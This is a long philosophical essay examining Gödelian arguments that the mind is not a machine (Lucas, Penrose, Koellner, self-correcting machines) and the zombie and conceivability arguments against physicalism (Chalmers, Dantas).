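1. If the system is consistent, there is an arithmetical statement that it can neither prove nor refute.
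2. If the system is consistent, it cannot prove that it is consistent.

Sieg (2020) recounts in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* that Gödel felt able to state the theorems for all such systems only because Turing had defined precisely what it means to follow rules mechanically.

Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number, which turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. He then constructed a statement *G* that amounts to "this system does not prove *G*". If the system proved *G*, it could check that proof by calculation, so it would also prove that it proves *G*. That contradicts *G*, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove *G*, which means that *G* is true. The system can reproduce this reasoning and prove "if this system is consistent, then *G*". A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency,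 because it would then also prove *G*.

Both *G* and the statement that the system is consistent have the form "every number has property *P*", where a machine can check whether any given number has *P*. Consistency, for example, amounts to the claim that no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1. Logicians call statements of this form Π<sub>1</sub> statements. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is another example. A single counterexample refutes a Π<sub>1</sub> statement, but checking numbers one at a time never proves it.

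### What Lucas's argument needs

Lucas published his argument in 1961, and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Penrose also drew conclusions about physics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he holds that consciousness must arise from quantum processes. The basic argument runs as follows:

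1. Suppose a machine has all my mathematical abilities. The statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system *F*.
2. *F* is consistent and contains arithmetic, so it does not prove its own Gödel sentence, *G*(*F*).
3. I can see that *G*(*F*) is true.
4. I can therefore prove something that the machine cannot, so it does not have all my abilities after all.

Step 2 requires the mathematician to be consistent, because *F* proves exactly what they can prove. Step 3 also requires them to *know* that *F* is consistent. Without that knowledge, they can establish only that *if* *F* is consistent, *G*(*F*) is true. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that *F* can prove this conditional too.

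Lucas claimed that people can see the truth of the Gödel sentence of *any* consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic. Raatikainen, in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, shows that if people could always tell whether a formal system was consistent, as this would require, they could settle every Π<sub>1</sub> statement. They would add the statement to a weak system of arithmetic and ask whether the result was consistent. If the statement were false, the weak system could verify a counterexample, so adding the statement would produce a contradiction. Nobody has shown that people have this ability, and our confidence in consistency varies. Almost no one doubts that PA is consistent, but when logicians add very strong axioms about infinite sets, the best evidence for consistency may be that nobody has found a contradiction yet.

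The logician Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, illustrates the difficulty with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that logicians can restate as a Π<sub>1</sub> statement. PA with the hypothesis added is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, so finding out whether that system is consistent requires settling the hypothesis, which nobody had done when Koellner wrote. Lucas's mathematician would need to be able to settle every Π<sub>1</sub> statement.

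Raatikainen also objects to talk of a machine's Gödel sentence. A Turing machine prints symbols, which form a theory only when someone uses a code to read them as statements. Under different codes, the same machine can correspond to very different theories. This recalls Kripke's point that a device's physical behaviour does not determine which function it computes. Lucas could fix a code in advance, but he would still have to show that the resulting theory is consistent.

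### A program too long to survey

Hilary Putnam had objected to arguments of this kind in 1960 and returned to the subject after *Shadows of the Mind* appeared. Buechner (2020) summarises his reply in *Using Kreisel's Way Out to Refute Lucas-Penrose-Putnam Anti-Functionalist Arguments*. A program that fully described human mathematical ability might be too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. People could not then prove that the program was consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, the program could not prove it either, so this would not reveal a difference between people and the program.

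Penrose answered that we could examine the system's axioms and rules one by one and see that each was correct, since we would hardly rely on rules we found dubious. Chalmers replied that the program might simulate a whole brain and look nothing like a list of axioms and rules. One could rewrite it as such a list, but the rules might be as complicated as the brain itself. Language models are already programs of this sort, and nobody could certify the 32 billion parameters in Qwen3-32B by reading them.

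In a reply to his critics in the journal *Psyche*, Penrose (1996) accepted that we might embody a sound procedure whose soundness we cannot establish. He thought this very far-fetched, because the procedure would have to deal correctly with questions that go beyond standard set theory, and such questions played no part in our ancestors' survival. He thought that natural selection had favoured a general, non-computational ability to understand.

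That is a fair challenge, but natural selection could equally have favoured a general ability to learn and reason that *is* computational. Gödel's theorems are consistent with both possibilities. Once the argument depends on what evolution probably produced, it is no longer a mathematical proof that the mind is not a machine.

### What an ideal mind could prove

Koellner's approach is to grant Lucas and Penrose very generous assumptions and then work out what follows. He compares three sets of statements:

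- *F* contains the statements that a given formal system proves.
- *K* contains the statements that an idealised human mind can prove, with no limit on its time, memory or attention.
- *T* contains the true statements.

Everyone in the debate assumes that the ideal mind proves only truths, so *K* is part of *T*. Two results then follow from Gödel's theorems:

$$F \subseteq T \;\Rightarrow\; F \neq T$$

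$$K(F \subseteq T) \;\Rightarrow\; F \neq K$$

According to one Gödelian argument, a formal system whose theorems are all true still cannot prove some truths, including its own consistency. Another argument concerns a formal system that the ideal mind can *prove* to be correct. The mind can then also prove that the system is consistent, which the system cannot do, so the two don't prove the same things.

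Lucas and Penrose need the conclusion *F* ≠ *K* for every *F*, without the condition. Gödel explained in a 1951 lecture why the condition can't be dropped. There might be some system *F*\* that proves exactly what the ideal mind can prove, provided that the mind cannot prove *F*\* correct. In that case, *F*\* would fail to prove some truth, and so would the ideal mind. The mind could not refute that truth either, because it proves no falsehoods.

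This gives *Gödel's disjunction*, the claim that either no machine can prove exactly what the ideal mind can prove, or there are mathematical truths that the ideal mind can never prove. Both could be true. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and can prove every mathematical truth, but he claimed to have established only the disjunction.

Koellner uses a formal theory called EAT to test whether anything stronger follows. EAT adds axioms about truth and about *K* to those of PA. Under these axioms, the ideal mind can prove every truth of elementary logic and everything that follows from what it can prove. It never proves a falsehood, and whenever it can prove something, it can prove that it can prove it. In the 1980s William Reinhardt showed that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT. He also showed that adding the claim that the ideal mind is equivalent to a machine produces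 no contradiction. Therefore, no valid argument from EAT's assumptions can show that the ideal mind is not equivalent to any machine.

Three claims that sound alike have different fates here:

| Claim about the ideal mind | Compatible with EAT? |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what the mind can prove | Yes |
| The mind can prove that some such machine exists | Yes |
| There is a particular machine that the mind can prove to be its equal | No |

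Reinhardt established the first and last results, and Timothy Carlson established the middle one in 2000. Someone can know that one of the tickets in a lottery will win without knowing which one. In the same way, the ideal mind could know that it was a machine without knowing which machine it was. Koellner suggests that people who thought they had refuted mechanism had shown only that the mind cannot know which machine it is.

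### How ideal is the ideal mind?

Koellner grants the idealisation for the sake of argument, but he doesn't trust it. There is little agreement about how ideal the mind is supposed to be. EAT assumes a form of logical omniscience, which Koellner already regards as unjustified. Most truths of elementary logic contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. He compares the debate to Kafka's castle, where everything proceeds rationally once one accepts an implausible scenario.

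His doubts do not weaken his case against Lucas, because if such strong assumptions about *K* fail to show that the mind is not a machine, weaker ones of the same kind will fail too. But they make it harder to say what Gödel's disjunction is about. We cannot simply replace the ideal mind with a real person, because a real mathematician, like Dantas's finite reasoner, proves only finitely many statements in a lifetime, and a machine could print them all from a list. On that reading, some machine trivially matches the mathematician, and the interesting question depends on what he would prove if he went on for ever.

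Different ways of removing the limits may give different answers. Wrigley (2022), in *Gödel's Disjunctive Argument*, examines Gödel's belief that the mind can settle every question of arithmetic. A mathematician can add a system's consistency as a new axiom, then do the same for the enlarged system, continuing through infinitely many stages and beyond. To do this safely, the mathematician must recognise which infinite orderings of stages are legitimate. Wrigley calls this the recursive-ordinal recognition ability and argues that we have it if and only if we can settle every arithmetical question. Giving the ideal mathematician this ability therefore assumes what Gödel wanted to show.

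### Penrose's later argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that most of its early critics overlooked. It does not require anyone to examine *F*. In the version that Penrose gave in 1996, a mathematician reasons like this:

1. Suppose that I am *F*, meaning that *F* contains every method of proof open to me.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so *F* is sound.
3. Let *F*′ be *F* with the extra assumption "I am *F*". Adding a true statement to a sound system leaves it sound, so *F*′ is sound.
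4. *G*(*F*′) is therefore true, and *F*′ does not prove it.
5. But I have just worked out that *if* I am *F*, then *G*(*F*′) is true. *F* contains all my methods, so *F* proves this conditional, and *F*′ therefore proves *G*(*F*′).
6. This contradicts step 4, so I am not *F*.

If this works, Putnam's reply no longer applies. The mathematician infers that *F* is sound from trust in his own reasoning, so it doesn't matter how long the program is.

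Chalmers found the argument free of the obvious flaws in earlier versions and traced its problem to the mathematician's certainty that his own methods are sound. That certainty leads to a contradiction without any assumption about machines. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern identifies two principles behind it: whatever I can prove is true, and once I have proved something, I can prove that I can prove it. John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the 1960s that the two are inconsistent when a reasoner applies them to all statements. The contradiction arises with a statement *D* that amounts to "I cannot prove *D*". If I could prove *D*, it would be true, and I could not prove it. So I cannot prove *D*. But this is what *D* claims, so I have now proved it.

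When the mathematician reaches a contradiction at step 6, he blames the assumption that he is *F*. But the same kind of contradiction arises without that assumption, so he has no reason to blame it. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound but cannot know beyond all doubt that we are.

Penrose replied that mathematicians obviously do trust their methods of proof, and that they avoid paradox by limiting the statements to which the trust applies. A reasoner that gives verdicts only on Π<sub>1</sub> statements can consistently believe that all its verdicts are correct, because *D* is not a Π<sub>1</sub> statement. But Stern shows that Penrose's argument also applies the two principles to claims such as "if I am *F*, then *G*(*F*′) is true", which are about what the mathematician can prove and are not statements of arithmetic. Limiting the principles to arithmetic removes the paradox, but it also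 removes two of the argument's steps. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, likewise finds that the usual restrictions either invalidate the reasoning or require further presuppositions.

Logicians have looked for a theory in which Penrose's argument could work. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), Koellner uses a theory called DTK, which allows statements about truth and provability to apply to one another without paradox. In DTK, Gödel's disjunction is provable, Penrose's argument is invalid, and neither half of the disjunction can be proved or refuted. Stern constructed a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but rejects the result as implausible because it relies on a pathological feature of that theory.

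### Mathematicians who make mistakes

These arguments concern mathematicians who never prove anything false. Turing had questioned whether such perfection was relevant before Lucas or Penrose wrote. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). He added that several theorems nearly establish this, but that they have no bearing on how intelligent a machine might be if it "makes no pretence at infallibility". *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) quotes this passage and adds that the Gödelian arguments require people to be right whenever they assert a Π<sub>1</sub> statement, which conflicts with the evidence that people make mistakes.

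A low error rate is not enough for the argument to work. Suppose a mathematician is wrong about one Π<sub>1</sub> statement in a thousand, and the errors are independent. The chance that 10,000 such assertions are all true is then only about 1 in 22,000. A single false assertion contradicts PA, because PA can verify the counterexample, so a mathematician who also accepts PA has contradictory beliefs. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a formal system built from all of the mathematician's assertions would prove 0 = 1, and Gödel's theorems set no limit on what such a system proves.

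Chalmers warns against treating this as the only objection to Penrose. If the argument worked for sound reasoners and failed for us only because we make mistakes, our unsoundness would be essential to our mathematical ability, which is hard to believe. The earlier objections avoid that consequence because they also apply to a perfect mathematician.

Penrose has long known of the objection from error. In his *Foreword* (2012) to the collection *A Computable Universe*, he lists it with two others, that our algorithm may be too complicated and that we do not know what it is. Buechner quotes Penrose's preface to a 1999 reprint of *The Emperor's New Mind*, where he admits that our capacity for understanding might be "only approximately correct". Buechner adds that Penrose promised to deal with this in *Shadows of the Mind* but did not.

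That charge is mistaken. Penrose's 1996 reply lists the passages in *Shadows* that deal with errors. Section 3.2 considers whether mathematical reasoning might be fundamentally unsound, and sections 3.4, 3.17 and 3.19 to 3.21 discuss mistakes that a reasoner could correct. Penrose argues that individual mathematicians often err but can normally find their mistakes, given enough time and perseverance. His claim is about what they can perceive in principle, and so about competence rather than performance.

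Penrose develops the point with imaginary robots that do mathematics and mark some of their conclusions as beyond doubt. His argument needs only a finite set of these conclusions. He says errors could block the argument only if a "conspiracy" prevented any computational procedure from weeding them out of that set.

This does not seem to close the gap. For any finite set of statements, there is a procedure that removes the false ones, because it can check each statement against a list of them. But the robots would have to *know* that their list was right. If it was right but they could not prove it, they would have a correct system whose correctness they could not establish, which is the position Gödel described. Buechner could therefore say that Penrose's treatment of errors fails, but not that Penrose leaves errors out.

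Penrose also warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, science would collapse with it. But a few errors need not have that effect, since engineers can rely on a body of calculations in which one result in a million is wrong. The Gödelian argument requires greater accuracy than that, because a single falsehood may make the whole system inconsistent.

### Evidence for consistency that falls short of proof

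People might also know that a system is consistent without being able to prove it. Georg Kreisel suggested this in 1972, and Buechner develops his remarks into what he calls Kreisel's way out. Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof of the system's consistency within the system, but people could still have good evidence for it, such as long experience of using the system without meeting a contradiction, or philosophical reflection on what its axioms mean.

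Suppose a mathematician is 99 percent confident that *F* is consistent. *G*(*F*) follows from the consistency of *F*, so she should be at least 99 percent confident that *G*(*F*) is true. A machine could weigh the same evidence and reach the same confidence. As Chalmers notes, a system can without contradiction learn from an outside source, such as perception, that it is consistent. The mathematician and the machine would then both have good reason to accept *G*(*F*), though neither would have proved it from the axioms of *F*.

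Kreisel himself had little faith in the evidence from experience. He pointed out that nobody has worked out which statistical principles would justify inferring a whole system's consistency from a record without contradictions. The worry is justified because the theorems people prove are not a random sample. Gottlob Frege published the first volume of his system for arithmetic in 1893, and only nine years later did Bertrand Russell write to tell him that it contained a contradiction.

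Kreisel also thought that people trust a system mainly because they have reflected on the intended meaning of its terms. If no machine could reflect in this way, people would have an ability that machines lack. But Gödel's theorems don't imply that machines can't reflect in this way, so that claim would need a separate argument. Buechner raises the same problem for Penrose's more recent suggestion that mathematicians trust the rules they use. Penrose would need to show that a machine could not trust them too.

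With a near-ideal mathematician who has strong evidence that *F* is consistent, the argument can still establish that people can know some truths that *F* does not prove, but it can no longer establish that no machine could know them in the same way.

### Machines that take back what they said

Mathematicians also withdraw statements, so a machine that models a community of mathematicians has to be able to withdraw statements too. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and eleven years later Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. Penrose counts this as a correctable error, and notes that Kempe's ideas contributed to the successful proof of 1976.

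Putnam and E. Mark Gold separately studied machines of this kind in 1965. *Hypercomputation* (2012) describes one that applies Putnam's idea to Goldbach's conjecture. The machine first prints "yes". It then checks the even numbers in order from 4, and if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, it prints "no" and stops. The first answer is correct if the conjecture is true, and the machine eventually corrects it if the conjecture is false.

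The same method works for all Π<sub>1</sub> statements at once. With the statements in a fixed order, the machine at stage *n* takes the first *n* and checks each for every number from 0 to *n*. We say it *believes* those for which it has found no counterexample. A *settled belief* is one that it adopts at some stage and never withdraws.

The machine's settled beliefs are exactly the true Π<sub>1</sub> statements, because it eventually reaches every true one and never finds a counterexample, and it eventually reaches a number that refutes each false one. These beliefs include the consistency of PA and the Gödel sentence of every consistent formal system to which Gödel's theorems apply, so for each such system the machine has settled beliefs that the system cannot prove.

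Gödel's theorem does not forbid this, even though each step is an ordinary calculation, because the theorem concerns lists that a machine can print without retracting anything. Suppose a machine printed only true Π<sub>1</sub> statements and never retracted one. Adding all of them to PA as axioms would give a formal system with only true theorems. TheGödel sentence expressing that system's consistency would be a true Π<sub>1</sub> statement that the system could not prove, so the machine would never have printed it. Therefore no such machine can print all the true Π<sub>1</sub> statements.

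The self-correcting machine doesn't do that either. At any stage its beliefs form a finite list that may contain falsehoods, and a list of everything it ever believed would contain many. In 1919 Pólya conjectured that, for every whole number *n* from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to *n* have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The smallest counterexample is 906,150,257, so the machine would believe the conjecture for more than 900 million stages.

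While it believed this, its checks would not distinguish the false belief from a settled one. Checking never shows that a belief is settled, because the next number might be a counterexample. A program that searches for proofs would let it certify some of its beliefs, but it could not certify all the settled ones without error. If it could, the certified beliefs would form a list of every true Π<sub>1</sub> statement with no retractions, which is impossible.

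This machine is not a good model of a mathematician, because it believes every Π<sub>1</sub> statement it meets until it finds a counterexample, and has no other reason for its beliefs. It will believe that an inconsistent system is consistent until it comes across the contradiction. Lucas could fairly say that people who accept a Gödel sentence reason better than this. But to show that people differ from every machine, he would need people who can tell, without ever being wrong, which of their beliefs are settled, and mathematicians in the 1880s could not do that with Kempe's theorem.

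In 1996 Penrose asked his critics how mathematicians could strive towards a standard of truth that is beyond computation, and come close to it, if they were only computational themselves. The machine does show how this is possible for Π<sub>1</sub> statements, by checking and correcting its verdicts. No machine can list exactly the true ones without retractions, but this one eventually reaches the right verdict on any particular statement and keeps it.

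Limits like Gödel's also apply to reasoners who correct their mistakes. *Incompleteness for stably consistent formal systems* (2020) argues that an only slightly idealised human is plausibly consistent only in the long run, after corrections, so Gödel's disjunction needs restating. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) proves versions of both incompleteness theorems for the settled output of self-correcting machines. It applies them to the statements of arithmetic on which humanity would eventually settle, assuming that these include everything PA proves. Either no self-correcting machine could produce those statements, or they fail a condition slightly stronger than consistency, or they leave out some true statement of arithmetic. *Incompleteness theorems via Turing category* (2024) calls it reasonable to suppose that an idealised mathematician's settled output would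 be sound, because mathematical knowledge appears to stabilise on truth.

A harder kind of statement is that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. Checking can't refute this as it can a false Π<sub>1</sub> statement, since a long search without success might only mean that the next pair is further away. No self-correcting machine can have settled beliefs that include every true statement of this form and no false ones.

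Settled belief is itself an idealisation, because it assumes that the machine runs for ever. A machine that shut down after checking the first 900 million numbers would never have withdrawn its belief in Pólya's conjecture. *Incompleteness theorems via Turing category* similarly imagines a human mathematician whose brain never deteriorates.

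## Ideal reflection: zombies and Mary

Lucas and Penrose need an ideal mathematician who can prove something that a machine cannot, whereas the zombie argument depends on an ideal reasoner who, however long it reflects, finds no contradiction in the idea of a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious. The people in such a world would be zombies in a stricter sense than Floridi's, because they would match us atom for atom, while his only had to behave like us.

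Chalmers uses the zombie argument against *physicalism*, also known as materialism, the view that the physical facts fix all the other facts, including those about consciousness. Frank Jackson argued against the same view with the story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any.

### The zombie argument

Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, uses *P* for the complete truth about the fundamental physics of the universe, and *Q* for some truth about experience, such as that somebody is conscious. The argument has three premises:

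1. *P* without *Q* is conceivable.
2. If *P* without *Q* is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If *P* without *Q* is possible, physicalism is false.

It follows that physicalism is false. "Possible" here means that things could have been that way, perhaps under different laws of nature. For example, nothing travels faster than light, but something might have under other laws.

Few philosophers dispute premise 3. If a world could have all of our physics and none of our experience, then, in Kripke's metaphor, God still had work to do after fixing the physical facts. Chalmers points out that the argument doesn't need zombies, since it would be enough if a physical duplicate of someone could briefly see a slightly different shade in the background.

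Premise 2 faces a well-known difficulty. Before chemists analysed water, nobody could rule out that it was something other than H<sub>2</sub>O. Yet according to Kripke, water could not have been anything else. Chalmers replies that people who conceive of water without H<sub>2</sub>O conceive of a possible world where lakes hold some other clear liquid, but they misdescribe that liquid as water. He argues that nobody could make this mistake about consciousness, because anything that feels like consciousness is consciousness.

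Chalmers admits that the physical half of the description leaves a gap. Physics describes what mass does, such as resist acceleration, but perhaps not what mass is in itself. If the hidden nature of matter gives rise to consciousness, a world could share all the structure that physics describes and still lack consciousness, without being a true duplicate of ours. Philosophers call this view *Russellian monism*, after Bertrand Russell. Chalmers therefore concludes that either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true. Many physicalists accept neither, because they reject premise 2. They agree that zombies are conceivable but deny that this shows anything about what is possible.

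The argument applies to machines as well as to brains. If a brain's physical structure doesn't guarantee experience, a robot's circuits don't either, and an engineer who knew every detail of those circuits could not deduce that the robot was conscious, even if it was. But the argument gives no reason to think brains are more likely than circuits to be conscious.

### Machines under the actual laws of nature

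Chalmers thinks that machines could in fact be conscious. We can conceive of a world without gravity, but in our world, masses attract one another. Similarly, laws of nature may connect physical systems with experience, even if things could have been otherwise. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers argues that under the actual laws, any system with the same detailed *functional organisation* as a conscious brain has the same experiences. A system's functional organisation is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, whatever they are made of.

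Chalmers asks us to imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. If the all-silicon version has no experience, then experience either vanishes suddenly, when somebody swaps a single neuron, or fades along the way. A sudden loss would be unlike anything in known physics. If experience fades, then at some halfway stage the person, whom Chalmers calls Joe, watches a basketball game and talks about the players' bright red and yellow uniforms while seeing only a dull pink. Joe is rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this very implausible and concludes that the silicon version would be conscious.

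The reasoning assumes that a rational, attentive person notices large changes in their own experience, but not that they notice every change. Chalmers concedes that Joe could miss a very mild difference made up of steps too small to notice. He also says that the argument is not a proof and leaves zombies logically possible.

The principle implies less about machine consciousness than it may seem to. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that it is compatible with laws of nature under which only brain-like materials can have the necessary organisation. It also covers only systems that are organised, in detail, like a conscious one. A chatbot isn't organised that much like a brain, so the principle doesn't tell us whether it is conscious.

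### What seems conceivable and what is

People can fail to notice a contradiction. Allen and Cumpa, in *The Necessity of Conceivability*, give the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved or refuted when they wrote. Someone might find both the hypothesis and its negation conceivable, although only one of them can be true. The example illustrates Chalmers's distinction between two kinds of conceivability. A statement is *prima facie* conceivable for someone who can't rule it out on first consideration. It is *ideally* conceivable if even ideal reflection could not rule it out without appeal to experience. Only ideal conceivability is supposed to show that something is possible.

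A scene that seems easy to picture can also hide a contradiction. In José Benardete's 1964 puzzle, infinitely many reapers are waiting for you. The first will kill you at 1 p.m. if you are still alive, the second at 12.30, the third at 12.15, and so on, each half as long after noon as the one before. You can't survive past noon, because some reaper would already have killed you. But no reaper can kill you, because you would first have to survive the next one in the series, who strikes earlier. Each reaper seems conceivable alone, but the whole collection is impossible.

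For this reason, Chalmers distinguishes *negative* conceivability, where reasoning cannot rule a statement out, from *positive* conceivability, where one can coherently imagine a situation in which the statement is true. He considers positive conceivability the safer guide to what is possible.

Ideal reflection still needs a definition. In 1998 Peter Menzies proposed an *ideal conceiver*, a subject with none of the cognitive limitations that make us distrust people's claims about what they can conceive. On his account, something is possible if and only if an ideal conceiver could conceive of it. Chalmers prefers to call a statement ideally conceivable if it seems conceivable to some possible thinker, with a justification that no better reasoning could defeat.

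Dantas (2016) points out in *Almost Ideal* that removing a reasoner's limits is not enough. One must also specify how it reasons, since a being with endless memory could still reason badly. Chalmers worries that an ideal conceiver might not be possible at all, because for every possible reasoner there might be a more sophisticated one, just as for every whole number there is a larger one. His own definition doesn't require a best reasoner. For each question there might be a reasoner able to settle it for good, even if no single reasoner could settle them all.

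Martínez, in *Ideal Negative Conceivability and the Halting Problem*, makes this worry precise. Suppose the ideal conceiver is a Turing machine. Turing proved that no such machine can work out whether each program will eventually stop. So for any machine, there are programs that never stop but that the machine can't rule out stopping. Mathematical falsehoods are impossible, so the claim that such a program stops is negatively conceivable for that machine but not possible.

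More powerful imaginary machines have the same limitation. One carries out infinitely many steps and then continues. Another does each step in half the time of the one before, so it finishes infinitely many steps in twice the time the first step takes. Both can tell which ordinary programs stop, but neither can do so for all programs written for machines of its own kind. Imagining a still better reasoner that simply gives the right answers would not help, because Chalmers insists that "better reasoning" must not mean being better at detecting what is possible, which would make the link between conceivability and possibility trivial.

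Martínez's examples show that failing to rule something out may not establish that it is possible, even for an extraordinarily powerful reasoner. Because the examples come from mathematics, they don't show that the idea of zombies contains a hidden contradiction. Chalmers can appeal instead to positive conceivability, since we don't imagine a situation in which an endless program stops, but only fail to prove that it doesn't.

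Allen and Cumpa raise a different problem. They treat conceiving as a psychological process. If an ideal reasoner is to be incapable of error, they argue, this process must work in every possible world, which conflicts with Chalmers's view that causal laws could have been different. The objection has some force against Menzies's definition, which depends on what a conceiver would do. It has less if ideal conceivability means only that no proof rules a statement out, because what can be proved does not depend on the laws of nature, just as 13 × 14 would still be 182 if different laws made pocket calculators malfunction.

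### Dantas's requirements

Dantas (2017), in *Ideal Reasoners Don’t Believe in Zombies*, tries to make the ideal exact. His ideal reasoner starts with no information from experience, and believes all the theorems of some logic and nothing else. He argues that if the zombie argument is to work, this logic must meet five requirements:

1. It can express the claim that *P* without *Q* is possible.
2. It proves that some statements are possible without proving that they are true.
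3. If it does not prove that a statement is false, it proves that the statement is possible.
4. It handles possibility correctly, so that whatever it proves is also necessary, and whatever is necessary is true.
5. It proves that *P* implies every truth that the physical facts fix.

The third requirement turns premise 2 into a rule of logic. The fifth is there because the argument takes the conceivability of *P* without *Q* to show that physics doesn't fix *Q*. For this inference to hold, it must be inconceivable that a physical duplicate of our world lacks anything physics does fix, such as the firing of a particular nerve cell.

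No finite reasoner can believe exactly the theorems of such a logic. Take any statement *A*. If the logic doesn't prove *A*, then by the third requirement it proves that *A* could be false. If it does prove *A*, then by the fourth it proves that *A* is necessary, so it can't also prove that *A* could be false. With ⊢ for "the logic proves" and ◇ for "possibly", this means that

$$\text{exactly one of } \vdash A \text{ and } \vdash \Diamond\neg A \text{ holds.}$$

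A finite reasoner reaches its beliefs one by one, following fixed rules, so a machine could list them. If the reasoner correctly judged, for every statement, whether it was a theorem, we could find out whether *A* was one by waiting for "*A* is a theorem" or "*A* is not a theorem" to appear. But in 1936 Alonzo Church proved that *first-order logic*, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", is undecidable, which means that no mechanical method can determine, for every statement, whether it is a logical truth.

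This step has a small gap, because some decidable systems contain all the theorems of first-order logic and more. Dantas needs to assume that the richer logic adds no theorems to the purely logical part of its language, which seems reasonable. If the logic also had to prove every truth of arithmetic, Gödel's theorem would rule out a finite reasoner anyway.

The fifth requirement raises a separate problem. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the laws and the present state of the world don't determine what happens next. *P* could then imply all the physical truths only if it listed where everything is at every moment. Chalmers is willing to include all this in *P*, but Dantas objects that there are infinitely many moments between any two times, so no finite reasoner could hold *P* in mind. The alternative is a reasoner that also accepts merely probable conclusions.

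### Does the ideal reasoner have to be finite?

Chalmers can question why finite reasoners matter here, since Premise 1 concerns what nobody could rule out, however powerful, and doesn't mention a finite being that completes the reflection. Dantas replies that if only an infinite being can complete it, we can hardly know what the result would be. He also doubts that such a being's methods would suit limited reasoners.

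Chalmers answers a similar objection by pointing out that we often know what an ideal reasoner would conclude on reflection. Such a reasoner would reject 0 = 1 and could not establish without experience that there is a table in this room. This is compatible with the undecidability of first-order logic, which means only that no single method works for every statement. We can still see that "there are at least two things" is not a truth of logic, since there could be only one thing.

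Chalmers therefore needs a general reason to believe that no proof leads from *P* to *Q*. Dantas quotes his argument, which has three steps. Physics describes only *structure and dynamics*, meaning how things are arranged and how they change. From such facts, one can deduce only more facts about structure and dynamics. Facts about consciousness are not of this kind. If all three claims are right, no reasoner could deduce *Q* from *P*, even with infinite memory.

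This is Chalmers's best reply to Dantas, but it makes little use of the ideal reasoner. His argument now depends mainly on the claim that facts about consciousness are not facts about structure and dynamics. A philosopher who thinks that being conscious just means having states with certain functions will reject that claim, and idealising the reasoner further will not settle the disagreement.

### A reasoner that changes its mind

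Dantas next describes a finite reasoner that can retract beliefs. It tentatively believes that a statement is possible until it finds a proof that the statement is false, and then it withdraws the belief. Like the self-correcting machines of Putnam and Gold, it reaches the ideal only in the limit, through its settled beliefs. Dantas assumes that a suitable logic exists for it to follow. No such logic can exist if ideal reflection must also settle every question of arithmetic, because the settled beliefs of such machines don't cover all those questions.

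The zombie argument is inconclusive for this reasoner. Suppose that after a million stages it has found no proof that *P* implies *Q*. It believes zombies are possible, but it might find a proof at the next stage.

How much a failed search for a proof should count depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. Dantas doesn't calculate the effect, but the formula for the silent agent in the marked-forehead puzzle applies here too. Suppose we begin by thinking it equally likely that a proof exists and that none does. If the search had a 90 percent chance of finding an existing proof, finding nothing raises the probability that there is no proof to 91 percent. If it had only a 10 percent chance, the probability rises to 53 percent. Nobody knows how likely the search was to succeed in the case of zombies. The argument from structure and dynamics matters so much to Chalmers because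 it doesn't rely on a failed search. He can also accept that his argument is inconclusive in Dantas's sense, since a sound argument can have premises that nobody is certain of.

### Would an ideal reasoner reject zombies?

Dantas goes further and argues that for some choices of *Q*, the ideal reasoner would come to believe that *P* implies *Q*, and so would not find zombies conceivable at all. The reasoning is as follows:

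1. The laws of physics determine which worlds are physically possible, and the probability of a statement depends on the proportion of those worlds in which it is true.
2. *P* therefore fixes the probability of *Q*, as well as how strongly *Q* correlates with any state of the brain.
3. Suppose that *Q* has a probability of at least 50 percent, and that some actual brain state *N* makes it more likely. Then *P* implies both that *N* occurs and that, given *N*, *Q* is more than 50 percent likely.
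4. A reasoner that accepts probable conclusions will therefore conclude that *P* implies *Q*.

We know such probabilities only from observation. So finding a *Q* for which the zombie argument works requires empirical information, and the argument no longer rests on reflection alone. Dantas thinks that "something is conscious" almost certainly fails as a choice of *Q*. He calculates that even if each of seven billion people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being conscious, the chance that at least one was conscious would be 99.9 percent.

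That figure treats people as independent cases. But if the question is whether brains like ours produce consciousness at all, the answer is the same for all seven billion people. Adding more people then helps no more than adding robots that all number their marbles from 0.

The weakest point is step 2. Dantas (2018), in *Necessariamente, provavelmente não sou um zumbi*, admits he has no idea how the ideal reasoner would work out the probability of consciousness from physics, since consciousness doesn't appear in the laws of physics. Chalmers can reply that the reasoner couldn't do it, because on his view the correlation between brains and experience depends on further laws that *P* doesn't contain. The worlds that obey our physics then include zombie worlds, and physics doesn't determine how much weight to give them. Assuming that it does begs the question against the zombie argument.

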